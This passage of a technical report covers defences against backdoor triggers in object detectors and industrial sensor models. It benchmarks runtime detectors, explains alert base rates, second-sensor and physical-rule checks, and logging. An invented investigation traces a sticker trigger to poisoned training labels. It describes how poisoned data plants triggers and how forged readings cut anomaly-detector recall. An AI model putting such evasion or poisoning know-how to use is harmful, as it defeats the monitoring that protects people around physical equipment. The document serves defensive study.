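and flags the picture if the score exceeds a threshold. The next table continues the example with invented values for v_s and a threshold of 0.

| Picture | v_b | v_s | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with a real person | 0.015 | 0.004 | −0.0028 | No |
| Trigger creates a false person | 0.00007 | 0.004 | 0.0010 | Yes |
| Trigger hides a person, another is visible | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.0112 | Yes |

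In the last row, the background test finds nothing wrong with the visible person, and only the stop sign reveals the trigger.

### TRACE's results and cost

The table gives the AUC for YOLOv5 on COCO. The researchers adapted STRIP and TeCo to object detection and rebuilt DetectorCleanse from its description because its code was not public.

| Effect of the trigger | TRACE | DetectorCleanse | TeCo | STRIP |
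|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false object appears | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| One object gets a false label | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Every object gets a false label | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Objects of one class vanish | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Objects of any class vanish | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| The whole scene vanishes | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Objects vanish when two ordinary objects appear together | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

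STRIP's poor results may be partly due to the adaptation, which averages the entropy over all the boxes in a picture and flags the picture if the average falls outside 0.3 to 0.7. If nine boxes each have an entropy of 0.55 and the tenth, triggered box has 0.10, the average is 0.505, so the picture is not flagged.

TRACE was better in every row, though it did worst when the trigger combined ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. The model detects these objects normally in most pictures, so its confidence in them varies as usual. Across all seven attacks, TRACE's average AUC was 0.90 on YOLOv5, 0.85 on Faster R-CNN and 0.82 on DETR.

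TRACE was not consistently worse at detecting triggers that make objects vanish than triggers that create false ones. On DETR, its AUC was 0.86 when objects of one class vanished and 0.83 for false objects. The difficulty is the amount of computation, since the recommended settings need 30 runs of the detector for the background test and 50 for the stop sign test.

Zhang and colleagues do not report the time per picture. At the normal speeds measured in the Detector Collapse tests, 80 extra runs would take about half a second on YOLOv5 and 7.5 seconds on Faster R-CNN, plus the time to prepare the pictures. Both are far longer than the 33 milliseconds between camera frames.

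They don't report a false-positive rate either, but we can roughly estimate one from their F1 score. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of triggered pictures that the method finds, and TRACE averaged 0.877 on YOLOv5. If half of the test pictures had triggers, and TRACE wrongly flagged as many clean pictures as it missed triggered ones, it would have flagged about 12% of the clean pictures. That would be far too many for a busy camera (the next section counts the false flags per day). A stricter threshold would lower the rate but miss more triggers.

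### ODPure: repairing the picture

A system that rejects a suspicious frame still has to do something without it. A car can't simply stop seeing for a moment. *ODPure*, from September 2026, tries to repair every picture so that the detector can continue working. It needs no access to the model's internals and proceeds in three steps:

- It makes 45 damaged copies of the picture, using TeCo's 15 corruptions at three severities.
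- An image generator trained on other pictures restores each copy. It knows what ordinary objects look like, so it tends to rebuild them and leave out the remains of a trigger.
- The detector processes all 45 restored copies, and ODPure keeps only objects that appear in enough of them.

The last step groups boxes with the same label. The distance between two boxes is 1 minus their IoU, plus a term for how far apart their centres are relative to the size of the picture. The two overlapping boxes in the earlier example of non-maximum suppression had an IoU of 0.67. In a picture 640 pixels wide, their distance would be 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.35, below the limit of 0.5, so they would count as neighbours. ODPure discards groups with fewer than about ten boxes and outputs the most confident box from each remaining group.

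The table shows results on COCO for a chessboard trigger. In the mAP scores, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the real object is at least 0.5.

| Effect and detector | mAP, clean pictures, no defence | mAP, triggered, no defence | mAP, triggered, ODPure | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ODPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, YOLOv5 | 52.8% | 0.4% | 52.0% | 94.6% | 1.5% |
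| False labels, Faster R-CNN | 49.7% | 6.3% | 47.0% | 91.9% | 16.3% |
| Missing objects, YOLOv5 | 54.0% | 52.4% | 54.1% | 99.9% | 25.4% |
| Missing objects, Faster R-CNN | 50.9% | 50.3% | 51.4% | 81.7% | 28.0% |
| False objects, YOLOv5 | 53.0% | 52.8% | 54.4% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| False objects, Faster R-CNN | 48.9% | 49.1% | 49.5% | 95.4% | 0.0% |

The first row shows the most impressive result. The trigger had made the detector almost useless, and ODPure restored it to within a point of its normal accuracy. ZIP, an earlier repair method for classifiers, reduced attack success nearly as far, to 2.8%, but left mAP at only 30.6%. ZIP degrades every image at the same fixed strength, which can remove the fine edges a detector needs.

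Missing objects again look like the hardest case, with about a quarter staying missing, but trigger size or pattern probably explains part of the gap between them and false objects. The triggers that hid objects were 29 pixels wide and those that created false ones only 15, so the comparison isn't fair. In another test, where every trigger was a 15-pixel picture of a Poké Ball, ODPure left 7% to 29% of the false objects and 18% to 35% of the missing ones.

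The restoration step seems to account for most of the reduction in the trigger's success. Without it, the trigger that hid objects from YOLOv5 still succeeded 94.5% of the time on COCO. Success was 30.0% with only the most effective corruption, a moderate blur, and 25.4% with all the corruptions.

The paper does not report running the full method on clean pictures, so it is uncertain how much the method lowers accuracy on them. The best indication is the mAP on repaired triggered pictures, which ranged from 2.7 points below to 4.7 points above the undefended detector's mAP on clean pictures, over the six COCO tests in the table and six more on another collection. Combining 45 results may improve accuracy by itself, which would help explain the gains. Because mAP is an average over all classes, it can still hide losses among small or rare objects.

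ODPure takes about 15 seconds per picture on an RTX 3090 graphics card, nearly all of it for restoration. A camera records 450 frames in that time, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 200 metres. The researchers suggest using ODPure for safety audits, cleaning data sets and checks by a remote server. They expect faster image generators to reduce the delay, but they haven't tested any.

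### Looking inside the model

An owner who has the model itself can avoid most of the repeated runs. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches. Each layer has several "attention heads" that set how much weight each patch gets. On a clean picture, different heads usually concentrate on different places. When there is a conspicuous trigger, nearly all of them concentrate on it, while a faint pattern across the whole picture affects some heads much more than others.

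DetectViT computes a score for each case. One is the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns, and the other is how much the heads differ in how concentrated their attention is. DetectViT takes the highest value of each score over all layers and flags the picture if either is more than three standard deviations above its average for 128 ordinary pictures, which can come from an unrelated collection.

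The same study retested TeCo on three attacks designed for such networks:

| Attack | TeCo, triggered pictures flagged | TeCo, clean pictures flagged | DetectViT, triggered pictures flagged | DetectViT, clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 78% | 62% | 100% | 1.6% |
| TrojViT | 55% | 52% | 91% | 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | 99% | 40% | 100% | 0.2% |

TeCo did well on transformers in its own paper, so the weak results here probably come from the newer triggers, which the attackers had optimised for this type of network. With other collections of ordinary pictures, DetectViT's false-positive rate rose to as much as 20%, although the method still found at least 88% of the triggered pictures in every test. Huang and colleagues tested classifiers and a model that describes pictures in words, but no object detectors.

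TrojAI also produced methods that reject individual inputs. PSMA, which the previous section described as a way to correct a model's internal signals, has a simpler version that rejects suspicious inputs. A second network compares the model's signals for the new picture with those for clean reference pictures. Reese and colleagues report that it was right about 81% of pictures with one reference picture and 90% with 300.

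Rejection worked less well than correction. With 300 reference pictures, the trigger still succeeded 20% of the time, nearly three times as often as with correction. Accuracy was also lower, at 84% on backdoored models and 91% on clean ones. When the method mistakes a clean picture for a triggered one, rejection gives no answer, while correction may still give the right one.

A team from Boston University tried two other approaches. One calculates how strongly each part of the input influences the model's answer, since a trigger often has far more influence than its size would suggest. Reese and colleagues warn that this may not suit object detectors, where triggers often cause no clear anomaly in influence. The other runs the model five times with random neurons switched off and treats the input as suspicious if the model's confidence hardly drops. The team's report gives no separate error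 rates for either approach when used to check single inputs.

The same team also blurred pictures or removed their finest detail before passing them to the model, because many triggers are sharp, small-scale patterns. This takes very little time, but a large, smooth trigger could survive it, and a distant road sign may become unreadable.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Other material | Extra model runs per input | Reported time per input |
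|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Confidence for every class | Clean inputs | About 100 | – |
| TeCo | Label only | None | Up to 75 | 1.8 to 4.3 seconds |
| DetectorCleanse | Class confidences for every box | Clean objects and pictures | 100 for each box | – |
| TRACE | Boxes, labels and confidences | Public backgrounds and reference pictures | 80 | – |
| ODPure | Boxes, labels and confidences | Image restoration model | 45 | About 15 seconds |
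| DetectViT | Attention weights | 64 to 128 ordinary pictures | None | 0.01 to 0.02 seconds |

The times for TeCo and DetectViT come from the same graphics card, an RTX 4090. DetectViT's time includes the model's normal run, so the check adds almost no time.

Reese and colleagues suggest running a fast check on every input and a slower, more accurate method only on those it flags. If the fast check flags 5% of pictures and ODPure repairs only these, the average processing time falls from 15 seconds to 0.75 seconds per picture. That is still too slow for video on a single graphics card, and each flagged picture still waits 15 seconds. The combination also misses every trigger that the fast check misses.

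Attackers who know a defence can generally weaken it, though in the published tests this often cost them attack success or ordinary accuracy.

### Physical triggers, video and other data

The tests of TeCo, TRACE, ODPure and DetectViT all used stored still pictures. ODPure calls its Poké Ball a physical-world trigger, but it was pasted into the files digitally. TRACE's test on combinations of ordinary objects came closest to a physical one, because those objects were really in front of a camera, and TRACE did worst on these combinations.

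A real sticker looks different from one recording to the next, so the model's confidence may vary more with a sticker than with a pasted square that is identical in every image. That would make the sticker look more like a clean object in TRACE's background test. Measuring this would require recordings such as the videos of the bear T-shirt.

Video would give a detector more chances to catch a trigger. At half a second per check, TRACE could examine about two frames a second from a YOLOv5 camera, so a trigger that stays in view for ten seconds would get about 20 checks. These would reduce errors less than 20 independent checks would, because neighbouring frames are similar.

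STRIP mostly did poorly in the tests on radio signals and forecasting models described earlier. Part of the problem is finding a suitable disturbance. A model can still recognise objects in a blend of two street scenes, but a blend of two telemetry readings may be physically impossible. In the hypothetical pumping station, one clean reading has pump A running and pump B off, and another has the reverse. Their average has both pumps half on, which the station never reports. An alarm trained on normal operation would flag that average as abnormal even if neither reading contained a trigger, so a runtime detector for such data needs disturbances that keep the readings physically possible.

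## Finding triggers in the record of a system's errors

Suppose a camera system makes one decision a second, and its runtime detector wrongly flags 1% of clean frames. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the detector raises about 864 false flags a day. On one day of the year, a trigger appears in 20 frames and the detector catches 19 of them. Only 19 of that day's 883 flags are real, or about 2%. Over the year, the detector raises about 315,000 false flags, and the 19 real ones make up about 0.006% of the total.

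This is the base-rate problem. When triggers are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false flags. The share of flags that are real is

b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of inputs that carry a trigger, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Because b is so small, f matters far more than c. Catching all 20 frames would add one real flag to that day's list, while halving f would remove 432 false ones. For half of that day's flags to be real, f would have to be about 0.02%. For half of the year's flags to be real, it would have to be about 0.00006%.

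The lowest false-positive rate reported for DetectViT, 0.2%, is ten times the first of these limits and would give about 173 false flags a day. The 12% estimated for TRACE would give more than 10,000. Someone who needs ten seconds to judge a flag would spend about two and a half hours a day on the 883 flags from one camera. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies ask operators of industrial equipment to understand "how the false positives compare to the base rate of true positives".

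### Requiring several flags in a short time

A trigger that stays in view for 20 seconds produces many flags close together, while random false flags are spread over the day. The owner can therefore divide the day into 4,320 blocks of 20 seconds and look only at blocks with several flags, much like the 3-of-10 alert rule. The table shows how many blocks a day would cause a false alert if false flags are independent (second column) or if they always fill a whole block (third column).

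| Flags needed in a block | False alerts a day, independent flags | False alerts a day, flags in solid runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 787 | 43 |
| 2 | 73 | 43 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 43 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 43 |

If flags are independent, the rule of five gives about two false alerts a year. It still catches the trigger because, even if the 20 triggered frames straddle two blocks, one block contains at least ten of them, and the detector misses only one.

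In practice, false flags often come in runs, because whatever confuses the detector in one frame, such as low sun or a raindrop on the lens, is usually still there in the next. If even a tenth of the false flags came in solid runs, the rule of five would give about four false alerts a day, or 1,600 a year, instead of two a year.

An owner can fix some of these causes, for example by fitting a sunshade. Muting the alerts is riskier, because staff who ignore every alert at sunrise will also ignore a trigger that appears at sunrise. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, describes the same danger in detectors that keep learning during use, since someone who repeatedly provokes harmless alarms can teach such a detector to stay silent.

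The rule also misses short or scattered triggers. Three triggered frames are too few to produce five flags, and 20 frames spread over 20 different hours never produce five in the same hour. Finding these triggers requires a longer record and a way to tell which of the model's answers were wrong.

### A second sensor

How much a second check helps depends on whether it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a trigger hides a person from a camera in 95% of frames, and a separate thermal detector misses 5% of people. If the thermal detector's misses are unrelated to the trigger, both systems miss the person in 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.8%, of frames. If the trigger also works on the thermal detector, both could miss the person in close to 95% of frames.

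The way the owner combines the two outputs also matters. An alarm that sounds when either sensor reports a person is hard to suppress but easy to set off falsely. If both sensors must agree, a trigger that makes one of them miss a person silences the alarm. The owner can also act on either report and save every disagreement for later study. If each sensor independently misses 5% of people, they will disagree about 9.5% of them, so most disagreements are ordinary errors and the base-rate problem remains, though in a milder form.

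Feeding two sensors into one model isn't an independent check, because a trigger that reaches only one of them can still control the model's answer, as happened with MVX-Net. Two separately trained detectors, one for each sensor, would be a better test, because a printed pattern hardly shows up in a thermal image. But an object visible to both sensors, such as a heated sign with a printed pattern, could carry a trigger for each detector. Fog or a compromised data link could also affect both.

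### A second model

Running a second model on the same camera costs less than adding a second sensor. In the T-shirt experiment by Ma and colleagues, with poisoned data alone, Faster R-CNN usually found the wearer when the other three detectors did not. Paired with one of them, it would have disagreed almost every time the trigger appeared, except at the car park entrance, where the two would often have been wrong together.

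A second model with a different design protects less against false objects. Cheng and colleagues' poisoned data made all four of their detectors report false hair dryers more than 90% of the time. The second model should therefore be trained on different data as well as come from a different supplier. Two suppliers may have started from the same public picture collection or the same downloaded weights, so an owner has to ask them. CISA and its partners advise operators to require this information in contracts.

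Two models can also share a natural trigger even if nobody tampered with their training. If both learned from pictures in which forklifts always have a driver, both may be poor at recognising an empty one. An older version of the same model is the easiest to compare against, but NIST warns that earlier models may have the same flaw as the current one.

### Physical rules

For a water tank with straight sides,

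change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area.

If 30 cubic metres an hour flow into a tank and 18 flow out, a tank with a floor area of 20 square metres should rise by 30 centimetres in half an hour, so a reported rise of 2 centimetres is wrong. If each flow meter can be off by 2%, the calculation can be off by up to 2.4 centimetres, and the owner should allow a difference of about that size. This margin would hide a leak of less than about one cubic metre an hour.

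Checking readings against the water balance exposes false ones, including those used as a trigger. If the telemetry shows a second pump running but the outflow hasn't changed, the telemetry is probably false. The check doesn't expose a backdoor that makes the model ignore a real overflow, because the true readings fit the water balance. An alarm that sounds whenever the level reaches 95%, regardless of the model's output, would catch that failure.

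*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied a water treatment testbed with 23 such rules. One rule requires the inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the first tank's level reading drops to 500 millimetres or lower. Existing evasion attacks had only limited success when the plant also checked the rules. But with control over the readings, the researchers cut the accuracy of the neural-network detectors at two testbeds by more than 50% on average without breaking the rules.

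Physical relationships between sensors also make crude forgeries easy to spot. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tried to hide attacks by replaying old, normal readings. When they controlled less than 95% of the readings, this increased the number of alarms because the replayed values no longer matched the rest. But a more careful forgery of only 4 of 82 sensors cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

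Both studies concern evasion attacks, but the same rules apply to a backdoor trigger made of false readings. If the rules and the model both depend on readings that the attacker can change, both are vulnerable. A float switch with its own wire to the alarm avoids this problem. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually stop such attacks at the plant, but would somewhat hinder normal operation.

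### Human spot checks

People can recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, so they are a useful check on camera models, but they can review only a small part of the record. If a reviewer examines 500 random frames from the day with 20 triggered frames, the chance of seeing at least one of the 20 is about 11%. Random samples are better at finding frequent errors. If the trigger appeared in 1% of frames, the chance of seeing it in a sample of 500 would be more than 99%.

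Reviewers can spend most of their time on disagreements between sensors or models. They should also check some periods in which nothing seemed to happen, because suppressed alerts don't appear in a list of alerts. Reviewers are less likely to just agree with the model if they write down their own answer before seeing the model's.

This check is weaker when reviewers are tired. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for NIST based on three workshops and 87 publications, cites a concern that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. With radar images and radio signals, the reviewer also cannot see what is wrong.

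### What the log has to contain

Many systems save pictures only when they raise an alert. Those pictures are enough to investigate false positives, but when a trigger suppresses an alert, there is no picture to examine. The owner learns about a missed person or an overflowing tank from an injury report, another sensor or a wet floor, and then has to find that moment in the log.

| What to keep | Why an investigator needs it |
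|---|---|
| Raw input, including periods without alerts | To run the model again and look for the trigger |
| Scores below the alert threshold | To find objects that the model almost reported |
| Model version, file checksum and settings | To repeat the decision with exactly the same model |
| Training data version and date of training | To find out which update introduced the error |
| Accurate time from every sensor | To compare what they recorded at the same moment |
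| Operators' corrections and later reports | To know which answers were wrong |

Scores below the detection threshold can reveal suppression. When Chan and colleagues made people vanish from a detector's results, its confidence scores for them fell well below the threshold but not to zero. A log that includes low-scoring detections may therefore show a person whose score suddenly falls while a case or sign is in view. A two-stage detector may discard the region containing the person before classifying it, and then only the raw image will show the person.

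The storage needed depends on the sensor. At one reading a second, 43 telemetry channels take up about 30 megabytes a day, so an owner can keep them for years. A camera saving one 200-kilobyte picture a second produces 17 gigabytes a day. A radio receiver recording a million I/Q pairs a second, at two bytes per number, produces 346 gigabytes a day. For cameras and radios, the owner might keep everything for a few weeks, and after that only the scores, a random sample and anything someone has reported. Strong compression saves space but can erase a small trigger, so the model may give a different output when the recording is replayed.

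The log also needs protection, because an insider who can plant a backdoor may be able to delete the evidence. NIST advises organisations to preserve the integrity and origin of incident data and to record the data set version and training settings used for each model. Rao and colleagues list logs scattered across distributed systems as a barrier to monitoring. They also say that the correct answers needed to check a model's output are often late, costly or unavailable.

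### Errors with something in common

Errors caused by the same trigger tend to cluster. A sticker on one sign causes errors at that sign, while a trigger that someone wears causes errors wherever that person appears. If the trigger is a relationship between objects, such as a person under an umbrella, the errors' common feature may be hard to name.

In an invented example, a bus depot has a camera at each of five gates. The camera system should stop the automatic barrier when someone is standing in the lane. A separate radar detects people too, and staff check the stored pictures whenever the two disagree. Over several months, the cameras miss 6% of the people who cross. Someone groups the misses by gate and weekday and finds that the Gate 3 camera missed 12 of 40 people on Tuesdays, compared with the 2.4 expected at the overall rate.

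If the misses were independent, the chance of 12 or more in a particular group of 40 would be about 1 in 400,000. There are 35 combinations of gate and weekday, so the chance that at least one would look this bad is about 1 in 11,000. This correction matters because a search through thousands of combinations will turn up some striking ones by chance. The staff should also count each crossing once, since counting every frame would turn one slow crossing into dozens of errors.

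The camera missed 12 of 40 people. It missed 11 of the 13 who carried a tool case with a blue hexagonal sticker, but only 1 of the 27 who did not. The sticker is therefore worth testing as a trigger. The reflective vest is not, because all 40 people wore one.

### Telling the causes apart

Errors that share a visible feature may still have an innocent cause. The next table shows the results an investigator would usually expect for each of five possible causes. In every case, replaying the stored input through the same model should reproduce the error. If it doesn't, the investigator should first look for a different model version, damage from compression, an overloaded processor, or a change to the data between the sensor and the model.

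| Cause | Suspect pattern removed | Pattern added to clean inputs | Separately trained model, original input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Error usually disappears | Error in many different scenes | Usually correct |
| Natural trigger | Error usually disappears | Error in some scenes | May make the same error |
| Sensor fault | No change, unless the fault is the pattern | Error only when the fault is copied too | Usually wrong |
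| Spoofing | No change, because the whole reading is false | No consistent effect | Usually wrong |
| Change in conditions | No single pattern to remove | Error grows as the new condition becomes stronger | Often wrong |

Each test needs a control. Covering a sticker changes the picture even if the sticker isn't a trigger, so the investigator should compare the result with that of covering an equal area elsewhere. Adding a pattern can hide part of the object, so the investigator should repeat the test with a plain patch of the same size. If the pattern is too faint to see, trigger inversion may help reconstruct it.

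To recognise a sensor fault or spoofing, the investigator has to compare the model's input with actual conditions. For example, a dipstick can show whether a tank's level reading is correct. If the gauge displays the right level but the control room received a different value, someone or something changed the reading on the way. If the gauge is also wrong, a calibration test can reveal a fault.

An evasion attack can look very similar to a planted trigger, because a patch computed to fool the model may also work in many scenes. Testing the pattern on an earlier version of the model can help distinguish the two. If the pattern has no effect on the earlier version but works reliably after an update, the update probably introduced a backdoor. This isn't certain, because an evasion patch computed for the new version may also fail on the old one.

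Telling a planted trigger from a natural one is even harder. Planted triggers were more reliable than natural ones in TrojAI's image tests, but distance and poor light can weaken them, so the investigator also has to look at the training data.

### The sticker at Gate 3

The depot's staff begin with the 11 missed people who carried the sticker. They also collect 200 pictures of people without it, choosing pictures in which the current model, its previous version and another supplier's model all detect the person.

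| Test | People missed |
|---|---|
| Original pictures, current model | 11 of 11 |
| Sticker covered | 1 of 11 |
| Equal area of the case covered, sticker still visible | 10 of 11 |
| Sticker added to clean pictures, current model | 168 of 200 |
| Plain blue square added to clean pictures, current model | 9 of 200 |
| Sticker added to clean pictures, previous version | 10 of 200 |
| Sticker added to clean pictures, other supplier's model | 8 of 200 |

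The first three rows show that the error depends on the sticker. The radar and the pictures both show people in the lane, which rules out false readings, and removing the sticker restores detection without any change to the light or the camera. A patch of that size hides about 5% of people by itself, while the sticker hides 84%. The previous version and the other supplier's model show only the small effect, so the problem probably began with the last update.

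The supplier had trained the update on 9,000 additional pictures. In 160 of them, a person has the sticker, and in 150 of those, that person has no box. The annotators overlooked only 2% of the other people in the same pictures. One account had uploaded all 150 pictures with the missing boxes within two days. After the supplier retrained the model without the 160 pictures, the sticker hid 8 of 200 people from it.

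Poisoning is a reasonable suspicion at this point, but the contractor that uses the sticker may instead have asked the annotators to leave out its own staff for privacy reasons. The model would then have learned the same rule without anyone intending it. To find out which happened, the depot would need the supplier's messages and access records.

The depot can protect people before it knows the answer. It can go back to the previous version, which it has tested with this sticker, or let the radar stop the barrier until a repaired model is ready. Removing the stickers would also prevent these misses, but the update could contain another trigger.

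### What official guidance asks of operators

The two most detailed documents date from December 2025. CISA published its principles for operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment) with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NIST's draft profile covers AI in any organisation. Both documents are voluntary, although laws may bind an operator.

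| Subject | CISA and partners | NIST's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Log inputs, outputs and times, and define the limits of safe behaviour | Monitor inputs and outputs for attacks and unusual behaviour |
| Fallback | Set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and plan how to bypass the AI | Decide in advance what will trigger a return to an earlier model |
| After an incident | Include attacks on the AI and failures of the AI in response plans | Save model logs and data versions, and inform affected teams and suppliers |

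To follow the advice from CISA and its partners, the depot would write down in advance how many missed people would make staff switch off the camera system, and staff would practise running the gates without it. The agencies recommend human involvement in critical decisions and warn that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can escalate before an operator notices. The radar or a guard would therefore have to be able to stop the barrier even if the camera system reported an empty lane.

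NIST also suggests switching automatically to a trusted version of a model. The owner should first test that version for the suspected trigger, as the depot did, because an older file isn't necessarily clean. The public comment period on the draft has closed and NIST is reviewing the comments, according to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*.

In May 2025, the NSA and its partners published advice on securing AI data, with separate sections on poisoned data and on drift, the gradual change that can make a model less accurate. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to adopt that advice and strengthen their monitoring and threat detection. An operator needs both sections to interpret a rising error rate, because either a worn pump or a poisoned update can cause it.

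Agencies from eight countries also issued joint advice on the AI supply chain. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* names Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the participants. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists the six components the guidance covers: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. Someone could compromise any of them, so the depot's investigation should cover more than the weights file.

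For reporting, CISA and its partners point operators to voluntary information sharing. They also want suppliers to tell customers about signs that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Such a notice could warn the owners of other gates that use the same model.

Much of this is still hard to do. Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI, but their workshop participants raised several problems that apply equally to sensor models. Participants said they lacked standards to monitor against and weren't sure what to do when they detected an anomaly. They also didn't know where to report a model's strange behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary software vulnerability. The depot could tell its supplier about the sticker, but the supplier may have let the poisoned pictures in.
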